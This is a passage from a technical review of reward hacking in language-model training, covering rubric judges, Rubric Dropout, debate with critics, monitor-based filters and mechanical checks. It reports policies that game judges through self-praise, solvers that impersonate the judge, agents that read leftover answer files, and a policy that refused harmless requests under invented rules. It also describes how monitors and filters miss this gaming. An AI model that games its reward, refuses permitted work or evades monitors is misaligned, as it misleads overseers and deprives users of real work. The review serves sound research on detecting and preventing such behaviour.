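| Health, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

The odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps before any hacking, divides the odds that a good answer contained the feature by the odds that a poor answer did. Self-praise had a ratio of 0.53, so its odds were about half as high in good answers as in poor ones. The policy took longest to exploit features that were more common in poor answers, perhaps because training on the rubric score was making them less common. It exploited features that were about equally common in good and poor answers early on.

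Six runs are too few to rule out other explanations. The odds ratio also doesn't account for how often the policy writes the feature, which mattered in Lyu and colleagues' experiments with answer checkers. The CHERRL researchers suspect that the other two runs showed no reward hacking because the policy rarely wrote the feature.

The self-praise bias did the most damage. On HealthBench, the policy trained with it scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training on the rubric score alone. In the instruction-following runs, self-praise lowered the score on a strict test of instructions from 31.7 to 23.7. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a language-model judge, the same policy scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained policy's 10.3 and the unbiased run's 8.5.

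The last column of the table comes from a language-model agent that searches the training logs for signs of hacking. It is given the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores, but not how much of each score is bonus. The agent compares early and late outputs, proposes a possible shortcut, measures it with code and narrows down when the hacking began. Its six estimates of the starting step were off by 120 steps in total, and 82 of those came from the layout run, where hacking emerged gradually. General-purpose coding agents were off by 198 to 420 steps. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step in isolation, missed three of the six runs.

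The agent relies on late outputs to recognize what changed earlier, so it is better suited to working out afterwards when hacking began than to warning of it. Flagging single outputs during training is a different task. The comparison includes only runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

### Changing the criteria at every step

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. Rubric Dropout, a method from Yang and colleagues, leaves a random part of each rubric out of the reward and draws a new selection at the next step. It scores all the outputs for a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The judge already marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

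Suppose two outputs each lead their group by 4 points, one because of a single criterion worth 4 and the other because of four criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 2 points. But the first lead is always either 0 or 4, a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. Dropout therefore makes the reward noisier for tricks that satisfy a single criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

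They trained policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and an independent judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policies on separate benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about 20 times as much per token, so it would have been too expensive to use for the reward.

Without dropout, the largest medical policy's score from the independent judge peaked at 31% near step 240 and then declined. Its score from the training judge rose to 72%, and the gap between the judges grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the score from the independent judge fell from 67.5% to about 46%. By then, the policy's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

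The table shows the independent judge's average score between steps 400 and 600.

| Policy and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

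Dropping half the criteria also narrowed the average gap between the judges for the 8B policy, from 37.2 to 29.5 points in science and from 40.3 to 38.4 in medicine.

The medical gains could be chance. Yang and colleagues trained the 4B medical policy twice with half the criteria dropped, and the second run averaged 23.1, no better than training without dropout. The seven-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, although it comes from only one run per setting.

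Dropout mostly slowed the decline and changed peak scores little. Without dropout, the 8B science policy peaked at 67.5% near step 200, about ten points above the later average of the best dropout run. A developer who could find that peak, with an occasional independent check or perhaps the self-internalization gap, would do better to stop training there. Dropout is more useful when developers can't find the peak or have to train past it.

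Some criteria are near-copies, which weakens the method. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore tried grouping similarly worded criteria and dropping each group as a unit. This did better than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the largest difference came from the 4B medical policy, for which ordinary dropout had done better by 1.1 points in an earlier pair of runs.

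Dropping 60% of the criteria made the 8B model's medical score slightly lower than it was without dropout. Giving extra weight to criteria on which a group's outputs differ had the same effect, possibly because the policy is learning to game those criteria.

### When the stronger judge is deceived as well

All of these measurements use a stronger judge as the standard. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* describes policies that learned to deceive the stronger judge too. The researchers, from Meta and Yale, used GPT-OSS-120B as the stronger judge and trained smaller models to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. These smaller models judged the policies during training. Some gave a score immediately, while others had also learned from GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring.

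When the training judge scored responses without reasoning first, every policy eventually received high scores from it while its scores from the independent judge fell. Larger judges only delayed this. With reasoning judges, the independent judge's scores rose too, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 training steps. The scores alone suggested that reasoning judges had solved the problem.

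The researchers then read more than 100 outputs from the most successful policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B. It consistently refused harmless requests, made up a rule to justify the refusal, and praised its own response. The independent judge kept giving these outputs high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target this strategy.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 is the judge in Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the benchmark in the CHERRL tests. The policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing questions, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the hard prompts. Another policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared outputs in pairs, learned to add invented requirements that its own answer met. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, about the same as OpenAI's o3. The trick did not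 transfer as well for the two policies trained from Qwen models, which scored lower on this benchmark.

A judge's agreement with the independent judge did not predict how well policies trained with that judge would score. On an agreement scale where 100 is perfect, a 14-billion-parameter immediate judge that also received rubrics from the independent judge reached 89.7, and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 89.3. Yet the independent judge's scores fell for policies trained with the rubric-guided judge and rose for those trained with the reasoning judge. The scores fell again when the researchers trained reasoning judges without the independent judge's written reasoning. The judges trained with that reasoning had probably copied the independent judge's grading so closely that the same responses earned undeserved high scores from both.

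A single stronger judge can therefore give evidence of gaming but cannot rule it out. If its score falls while the training judge's score rises, the policy is probably gaming the reward, because a constant bias in either judge could not make the scores move in opposite directions. If both scores rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have found a weakness that the judges share. The gains from Rubric Dropout are higher scores from one independent judge, so they could also reflect a shared weakness.

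Adding judges from other developers may not settle the question, since their mistakes often overlap. A judge that supplied the training judge's own training data is also a poor choice for checking the result, even if it never sets the reward. Reading a sample of outputs takes little time and can supplement any panel of judges, since a person who read a handful of the refusals would have spotted the trick at once.

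### Frequent, mild audits

A developer can also run resource-intensive checks on a small share of the outputs during training. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested such audits on small policies with one to two billion parameters. They trained the policies with two learned reward models instead of rubric judges, but the weakness was similar because neither model checked facts. One gave higher scores to confident details, and policies trained with it made up information about nonexistent books, laws and towns in at least 97% of tests. The other gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and policies trained with it left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually by explaining how to look the answer up.

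"Rent" is an economist's term, used here for the part of the reward that two better reward models don't support. An output that escapes the audit receives the ordinary reward. An audited output receives

reward = better models' average score − fine × rent above a tolerance

The researchers varied how often audits happened and how large the fine was, while keeping the product of the two constant. Two Gemma 4 judges that were not used in the reward then compared the policy's answers from before and after training.

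| Outputs audited | Fine | Win rate over the starting version |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 66.6% |
| 2%, at random | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5%, at random | 20 | 70.8% |
| 20%, at random | 5 | 71.4% |
| About 8%, targeted | 20 | 73.1% |

Frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones, probably because a very large penalty lets a few unlucky outputs dominate the update. The win rate rose by about 3.9 points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5).

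Unlike GRPO, the researchers' algorithm did not divide rewards by their standard deviation. Under GRPO, if seven of eight outputs have equal rewards and the eighth is fined, the eighth's advantage is −2.47 whether the fine is 5 or 50. The frequency of audits would then matter more than the size of the fine, though the experiment did not test this.

The targeted audits checked outputs that one reward model scored much higher than another. They gave the best win rate, but the share of outputs audited grew from the planned 5% to 8.2% as the policy changed. Each targeted audit was about as effective as a random one. There was also weak evidence that the policy had learned to keep some outputs just below the audit threshold.

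Two better-known remedies did worse than no audit. A length penalty lowered the win rate to 60.4%, and using the lower of two reward models' scores as the reward lowered it to 61.4%. Other ways of combining judges may work better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trains policies on rubric scores from several judges and uses the disagreement between them as part of the training signal.

### Adding a rule to the rubric score

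Self-praise also appears when researchers haven't deliberately rewarded it. The Qwen team saw this while training *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model that predicts what a terminal, website or other computer environment will return after an AI agent acts. A judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factuality and consistency. The policy learned to insert remarks such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions.

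For some of the training data, a program could check whether a prediction was right. The team put the judge's total and the program's result on the same scale, up to 25 points, and combined them in a ratio of 9 to 1. Self-praise can't change the program's part of the reward, but that part is small. If the ratio is a weighted sum, failing the program's check lowers the reward by 2.5 points, while self-praise that raises all five of the judge's scores by one adds 4.5. The gate that Fan and colleagues used for programming is stricter, because no reasoning score can make up for a failed test.

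Two other measures target self-praise more directly. First, the judge's instructions separate content with only one correct form from content that can vary. The judge requires an exact match for the fixed content, so praise inserted there earns nothing. Second, the software sends the judge only the text marked as the prediction, so self-praise in the policy's reasoning can't affect the score.

The team reports that training with the combined reward was stable. Progress was slow when a judge was instead asked which of two predictions was closer to the real output, and there was almost none when it was asked whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, also cites work in which a mixture of rule-checked problems and rubric-scored questions trained better policies than either did alone. However, exact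 matching requires a recording of what the environment returned, and no equivalent exists for an essay or a piece of medical advice.

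## Debate: adding a critic to help a weak judge

When no program can check an output, a second player can point out any flaws to the judge. In debate training, one player, the solver, writes a solution, and another, the critic, argues that it is wrong. A weaker judge reads the solution and the criticism, then decides whether the solution is correct. The judge is frozen, meaning training never changes its parameters.

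In the main experiment on this method, the judge votes eight times on each exchange:

solver's reward = votes for the solution ÷ 8

critic's reward = 1 − solver's reward

If six of the eight votes go to the solver, it gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Raising one player's reward lowers the other's by the same amount, so the critic has a reason to expose any trick the solver uses to fool the judge.

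Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems this way, with a person as the judge. Their central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose a player gives a false count of the prime numbers below a million. The judge cannot check the whole count, but can ask how many primes lie in each half of the range. At least one of those counts must also be false, and the opponent points to it. After about 20 halvings, one number is left, and the judge can test it. Irving and colleagues offer such cases only as analogies, because the cases assume perfect players and a judge that makes no mistake at the last step, whereas a language-model judge can be fooled there too.

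Early training experiments assigned each debater an answer to defend. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a debater had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In the newer version, the solver chooses its own answer, so training can improve the answer itself.

### A test with a stronger policy and a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues ran the main experiment at Google DeepMind and reported it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training on a model's verdicts. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the AIME competition. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

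One policy wrote both the solutions and the critiques, with a different prompt for each role, and each role got about half of every training batch. In either role, the policy could reason privately before writing. The judge saw only the solution and the critique, and decided whether the final answer was correct. In this setup, the researchers used the reference answers only as a hidden check. For comparison, they also trained the policy with the judge alone and, separately, with the reference answers as the reward.

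The researchers measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the truth, and treated a falling coefficient as the sign of reward hacking. The coefficient is 1 when every verdict is right, 0 when the verdicts are uncorrelated with correctness, and −1 when every verdict is wrong. For a policy that is right 20% of the time and a judge that accepts 95% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.30. If the false-positive rate rises to 95%, the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and the coefficient falls to 0. False acceptances and false rejections can cancel out in the judge–truth gap, but both lower the coefficient.

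| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 77.3% |

Debate gained 2.1 points over the judge alone, and the reference answers gained 4.7. Kenton and colleagues therefore report that debate recovered 45% of the gap.

That percentage is imprecise because it comes from three runs with the judge alone, four with debate and only one with reference answers. If the true peak with reference answers were 75.9%, the lower bound of its 95% interval, the same gain would be about two-thirds of the gap. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

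### Why holding the peak matters more

With the judge alone, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising and the judge's coefficient declined. With debate, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there.

A developer can stop training at the peak only by measuring accuracy, which requires reference answers. Anyone who had those could use them as the reward instead of the judge. On tasks that need a judge, a developer would therefore reach the 72.6% only by luck, and training for too long would produce a worse policy with a higher reward. The stopping point matters much less with debate.

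Debate was stable but took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver and partly because the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable.

Two simpler remedies did worse than the judge alone. When the judge picked the better of two solutions, the policy gamed it faster. When the solver had to write in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

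### What the critic prevented

Without a critic, the solver learned to write the verdict itself. In one problem, a boss puts letters numbered 1 to 9 on top of a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order, and the secretary always types the top letter. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing any letters that are left. The solver assumed that letter 9 would be typed first in the afternoon, so it counted only which of letters 1 to 7 might remain and answered 2⁷, or 128. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 may already have been typed or may arrive at any point in the afternoon.

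The solver then added comments in the names of the judge and an absent critic, including "Bob can't find flaws", and the judge accepted the answer. About 90% of solutions contained such impersonation by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The solver trained with a critic did not develop these tricks, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. A good critique could be short. In a problem about the smallest value of an expression, the solver found a lower limit for one quantity, assumed that the quantity could reach it, and gave an answer of about 15.86. The critic pointed out in under 100 words that the limit was unattainable, and the judge ruled against the solver. (The true minimum is about 15.97.)

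Skill at persuading the judge also seems to carry over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the data, the policy rewarded with reference answers did much worse on new problems than on its training problems, while the policy rewarded by the judge lost less of its reward. This fits the earlier evidence that flaws of form are the most dangerous.

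### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues tested a judge that couldn't solve the problems itself by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the solver quickly gamed this judge. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver answer the critique slowed it further, so that accuracy nearly matched that of the standard judge with a critic. In preliminary runs, letting the solver answer the critique didn't help the standard judge.

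The exchanges themselves were less encouraging, because the critic mostly bluffed against the weakened judge. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and wrote in capitals. The judge was easily swayed when the solver could not reply. In one exchange with a rebuttal, the critic cast vague doubt on a correct derivative, the solver replied that the calculation was standard, and the judge accepted the solution. The rebuttal round probably helped partly by giving the solver a chance to undo damage the critic had done. But the solver's rebuttals grew more accusatory over time.

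Changing the players' instructions made little difference. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and another told it to present the strongest case against every solution. After training, critics with either prompt behaved the same way, because confirming a correct solution earns the critic close to nothing, while a quibble about the problem's wording that wins one vote in eight earns 0.125. A solver told to give convincing wrong answers still learned to solve the problems, and its performance peaked at a similar level.

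### Critics that win by length

The critic's reward also depends on a fallible judge, so the critic can game the judge. In preliminary runs with no word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long objections. A blog post by two of the researchers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton, with the same title as the paper, adds that accuracy collapsed in these runs. If the judge rejects nearly everything, a correct solution gets no more reward than a wrong one, so the solver has nothing to learn from.

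The remedy was to limit critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words and to penalize any excess in proportion to its length. The solution and the private reasoning had no limit. Accuracy followed a similar course with all three limits. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but accuracy did not fall.

A subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain, though, so the critic may find a real flaw but lack the space to convince the judge. A longer limit would let the critic explain more but also bring back some of the advantage of length. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless something restricts the players.

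Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry less about the critic's honesty than about the word limit. Only the solver's first answer is used in deployment, so they compare the critic to a motivated defense attorney who attacks the solution as hard as possible. A solution that withstands unfair attacks should also withstand fair ones. The weakness of this argument is that both players are the same model, so training that rewards the critic for bluffing also changes the parameters the solver will use after deployment. Kenton and colleagues leave the question of how debate affects traits such as deception to future work.

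### A rival result

Kenton and colleagues compare their findings with a concurrent project by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. Their solver also became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with harsh, spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a version with more turns, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

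Accuracy can rise even while the judge gets worse, as long as the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to task difficulty. The other project's policy could already solve most of its problems, and its judge could already grade the answers well, so debate had little left to improve. They think this is why that team had to weaken its policy by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. In their own experiment, they used more capable models and harder problems, and updated all of the policy's parameters.

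These differences may matter, but the word limit seems at least as important. Without it, Kenton and colleagues' critic also overwhelmed the judge, even with the harder problems and stronger models. In both projects, an unrestricted critic exploited a weak judge. Their conclusions differ on whether debate can work well with a restricted critic, and only Kenton and colleagues have tested that with short critiques.

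### When a critic is worth adding

Experiments without training help show when adding a critic works. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of a strong model and a weaker judge on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. They compared debate with a condition in which the solver argued for its own answer and no critic replied. Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 14 to 16 points in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. In those three pairs, the judge's false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and it rejected correct answers about as often as it did without the critic.

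In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the objection without checking it. A developer can test for both conditions before training by using problems with known answers, but a critic that passes may behave differently once it has learned what wins votes.

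Elasky and colleagues found that a rebuttal made no difference. Their critics had not been trained to win, so there may have been fewer bluffs to answer than in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. The research group Arcadia Alignment found that a rebuttal helped on programming problems and logic puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal proofs.

Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and favoring those the judge scored highest. On programming problems, selecting more strongly for the judge's score lowered accuracy, but adding a critic reversed this effect. Choosing the most damaging of several critiques brought no measurable further improvement, so an untrained critic seemed to be enough. Kenton and colleagues, however, consider it essential to train the critic along with the solver, because in their preliminary runs adding a frozen critic worked no better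 than using the judge alone.

Both could be right. Picking from a few dozen samples puts much less pressure on a critic than a long training run, which gives the solver time to learn what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment's main test also covered only 28 problems and did not let players reason privately, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from a better critic.

A more direct way to get honest critiques is to reward the critic for being right. Kenton and colleagues tried this with reference answers. The critic could learn to classify solutions as correct or wrong, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the true verdict, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or seldom changed.

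Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, rewarded critics according to whether a solver's revised answer was correct. Depending on the exact formula, the critics became too timid and left wrong answers alone, or too aggressive and talked the solver out of right ones. Rewarding them first for telling right from wrong fixed this. But both of these rewards need reference answers, which debate is supposed to do without. (Rewarding critiques for resembling human ones needs human labels instead.)

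### Beyond mathematics

Kenton and colleagues' positive result depends on two features of mathematics. A correct solution has no real error in its answer, so a critic attacking it must quibble or invent one. And the judge can often expose an invented error by calculating. For instance, when a critic objected to a correct solution to a problem about a geometric sequence, the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

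Neither feature is reliable for an essay or a research plan. Even an excellent essay leaves something out, so a critic can raise a true objection to good and bad work alike, and the judge has to decide how much it matters, which no calculation can settle. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones in such domains. The failure in both projects probably carries over more easily than the success, because it needs only a judge that the critic can sway.

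In this experiment, however, the judge had to rule on the final answer even when the reasoning was flawed. A judge that accepted the critic's objection to one step still had to work out whether the answer was right. In a task where sound reasoning is the goal, pointing out the flaw would be enough. That kind of task is closer to what Irving and colleagues had in mind.

For tasks without reference answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring progress with a more powerful judge that isn't used in training. This judge could reveal a critic that wins by length or bluster. But it may be fooled in the same way as the weaker judge, as happened with the policies that learned to refuse harmless requests, so its scores would be weaker evidence than the accuracy Kenton and colleagues could measure in mathematics.

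## Filtering suspect outputs during training

A filter acts on outputs that the judge may already have accepted, whereas a critic helps the judge reject bad ones. When the filter is a second model, called a monitor, the training software can drop the outputs it flags, penalize them or change their reward. The leakage detectors for hints and the pass-or-fail gates for tutors were filters for particular faults. A general monitor also has to recognize gaming that its developers did not foresee.

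Suppose a policy produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them gamed. If the monitor catches 80% of the gamed outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, it catches 40, misses 10 and flags about 48 sound outputs, so more than half of its flags are false alarms. Dropping everything it flags still cuts the gamed share from 5% to 1.1%. But if gaming spreads to half of all outputs, the same monitor misses 100 of the 500 gamed outputs, which then make up 17% of what is left.

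When a filter catches only some of the outputs that fool the judge, GRPO gives extra weight to the ones it misses. If three outputs in a group of eight fool the judge and the other five fail, each of the three has an advantage of 1.21. If the filter then cancels the reward of two, the remaining one's advantage rises to 2.47, or to 2.04 if the filter drops the two from the group altogether. The total push towards gaming gets smaller, but the kind of gaming that the filter misses gets more reinforcement from each success.

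### Three tasks with known loopholes

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* tests monitors on three tasks, each with a loophole that the researchers understood:

- In programming, passing the tests earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5, but a program could replace the tests with its own.
- In medical advice, agreeing with a physician's reference answer earned 1 point, and agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion earned half a point.
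- In short biographies, the reward combined scores for detail, accuracy and quality, but detail counted double.

The policy, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit all three without prompting or preparation. In the biographies, its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 while its accuracy score, the share of claims that a reference text supported, fell from 0.23 to 0.11. The researchers ran each set-up ten times with GRPO.

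The researchers' main monitor was Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. Its prompt described the grading without mentioning the loophole. The monitor scored outputs from 0 (a genuine attempt) to 10 (no genuine attempt at all), with 5 meaning a mixture of real work and material aimed at the grader. The researchers used labelled outputs to choose a threshold for each task, aiming to flag 5% of the sound ones.

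| Task | Gamed outputs caught | Sound outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 67% | 3.5% |
| Medical advice | 14% | 3.2% |
| Biographies | 29% | 25% |

The monitor was much better at spotting replaced tests than flattery or invented facts. In the biographies, even the strictest threshold flagged a quarter of the sound outputs. This calibration also required examples of the gaming, which developers won't have if they don't know about the loophole.

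### Penalties and dropped outputs

The researchers compared a fixed penalty, a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, and dropping flagged outputs. On programming problems, most runs with a fixed penalty of 3 points still ended in gaming, and the policy solved only slightly more problems than before training.

They calculate average rewards under a hypothetical monitor that is right 90% of the time. A gamed program earns 3.5 points but loses 3 of them nine times in ten, so it averages 0.8. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and averages 1.25 after false alarms, so honest work scores higher. The same calculation for the real monitor, which caught 67% of gamed programs, gives 1.48 for gaming and 1.45 for honest work, so the penalty was too weak even before the policy had adapted to the monitor.

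A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. GLM 5.1, a more capable judge than Qwen3-235B, also caught 67% of gamed programs and flagged 4.2% of sound ones. Yet policies trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of new problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3-235B. Simulated monitors that made random errors 10% or 30% of the time left no pattern to exploit. They did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

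In the first three runs with the Qwen monitor, its accuracy fell by 43% during training. Three other judges not used in training lost 30% to 34% of their accuracy on the same runs, so monitors seem to share weaknesses, as judges do.

Mild penalties failed to stop the gaming. Heavy ones could wreck the policy: in 40% of runs with a double-strength proportional penalty, it ended up producing almost nothing but wrong answers. (Those runs used a monitor that reads the policy's internal activity instead of its text.)

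Dropping flagged outputs worked no better than penalizing them when the monitor was a language model. Even with perfect labels, when the researchers dropped every output that replaced the tests and failed to solve the problem, gaming still took over in four of ten runs. Programs that replaced the tests but also contained a correct solution did not count as gamed, so they stayed in the training data and earned full reward. Training therefore kept reinforcing the habit of replacing the tests. A filter needs to target the behavior itself, even when it doesn't affect the result.

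Using easier problems also reduced gaming. Without a monitor, every run on hard programming problems ended in gaming, compared with 60% of runs on easier ones, where gaming also started about 70 steps later. Doubling the length of the easier runs changed little, so the easier problems prevented some gaming rather than just delaying it. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' finding that empty answers spread only on hard problems.

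For the other two tasks, the researchers combined easier problems with a more capable judge and a lower threshold for flagging. The rate of gaming in medical advice fell by 23 percentage points, to the level of a policy trained without the loophole, with no loss of performance. In the biographies, it fell by 86 points, whereas the original monitor had not reduced it.

The biographies still weren't very accurate. They scored 0.32 for accuracy, compared with 0.49 when the researchers trained a policy without the double weight on detail. The researchers counted a biography as gamed only if its accuracy was below 0.20 and its detail above 0.70, so a biography could contain many invented facts without being counted.

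These results come from one small policy that did not reason before answering. Other studies also report partial success. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), penalties and a one-off filter on the fine-tuning examples both brought gaming below 20% and preserved honest performance, but they relied on some access to the true result. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes a filter that recovered much of a policy's real ability, though the policy still did worse than one trained without loopholes.

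### Checks that use no model

A monitor can make mistakes like any other judge. Wahi (2026) argues in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that a mechanical check should be able to overrule a model's approval, and never the reverse. The evidence comes from improving prompts and agents, where one model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and the software keeps the versions that score best. This search changes no model's parameters, but it can still exploit errors in the score.

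In one case, agents that reviewed contracts could open files left over from earlier evaluations, and these files contained the expected answers. The agents passed all 47 test cases, but only 68.1% in a clean workspace without file access. A better judge would not have helped, because the submitted answers matched the answer key.

In another case, the rewriting model filled an agent's explanations with keywords the judge favored. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects.

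Wahi also tuned a judge of code quality until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a subset of 15 software directories. On the full set of 54, agreement was 51.9%. People had labelled only 15 directories, and a model tuned to imitate them had labelled the other 39. The tuning subset was probably those same 15, in which case the judge matched 12 of 15 human labels and 16 of 39 model labels. Some of the drop may therefore come from the change of labeller rather than from overfitting.

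In one unusual failure, the rewriting model replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder, and the judge stopped giving ratings. The software filled in a 3 out of 5 for each missing rating. That was closer to the typical human rating than the judge's real scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the software selected the broken version.

Wahi's remedies are mostly simple. Agents run in a clean workspace. Software limits the size of each edit, rejects new instructions to read files or run commands, and checks that the output format still works. When there are enough test cases, some are withheld from the rewriting model.

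The test set also includes a case that no honest agent can pass. The idea came from a contract case whose answer key mistakenly required the agent to flag a full stop as a fatal violation. The agents with access to the answer files passed it, which showed that they had used them. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately, so that a perfect score triggers an audit.

In about 50 rounds of rewriting, these safeguards rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of the 13 had passed both the mechanical checks and a model's review, and were caught only by rerunning the test cases. One of these had cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. That rerun also relies partly on a model, because a language-model judge scores some of the tests. At least two of the other rejected changes were probably harmless, since the rewriting model's instructions allowed more examples than the check did.

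A mechanical check finds only what someone wrote it to find, so it makes sense to have a model review outputs as well. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using both for programming tasks. The developers graded each submission in a separate environment, after removing files and project history that could reveal the reference solution. A model then examined the submissions that passed the tests, and those it classified as successful hacks received no reward.

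### What remains when the gaming stops

A filter can reduce gaming without removing the policy's learned tendency to exploit loopholes. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter policy on an arithmetic puzzle with three loopholes and used a monitor that could detect only one. After training with a penalty, the policy never used the detectable loophole but used another in about 26% of its outputs, which a developer relying on the monitor would have missed.

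In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied what a policy learns before it starts gaming. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy on programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses. They kept a complete set hidden as a check. At intervals, they showed the policy a fixed collection of solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might exploit a gap in the tests. Two other models rated the replies from 0 to 5. The overall score was the share of gamed solutions for which all three replies received at least a 4.

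The ability to judge correctness emerged at about step 27, the ability to predict the test results at step 47, and the ability to explain the exploit at step 103. Sustained gaming began only at about step 164. A high overall score also helped predict later gaming. Among versions of the policy that gamed less than 5% of the time, those with high scores gamed 37% of the time 20 steps later.

At about step 180, when 40% of outputs were gamed, the researchers copied the policy and continued training each copy with a different reward. When they fixed two of the three weaknesses, the policy shifted to exploiting the third, which accounted for 85% to 91% of its gaming. When they switched to the complete tests, gaming fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%.

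This second change is equivalent to a perfect filter, because gamed outputs no longer received any reward. Yet the overall score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps with the complete tests, the researchers brought back the flawed ones. Sustained gaming returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

The high score does not by itself show a tendency to cheat, because a good software tester can also explain how a flawed test might be fooled. Rewarding correct programs does not push a policy to lose this knowledge. The quick return of gaming is stronger evidence that something remained, but there may be a simpler explanation. The policy was still gaming 3% of the time, so it didn't have to rediscover the exploits, and according to Lyu and colleagues, a pattern that already appears that often can spread quickly. Beigi and colleagues did not test whether longer training with the complete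 tests would have removed the last 3%.

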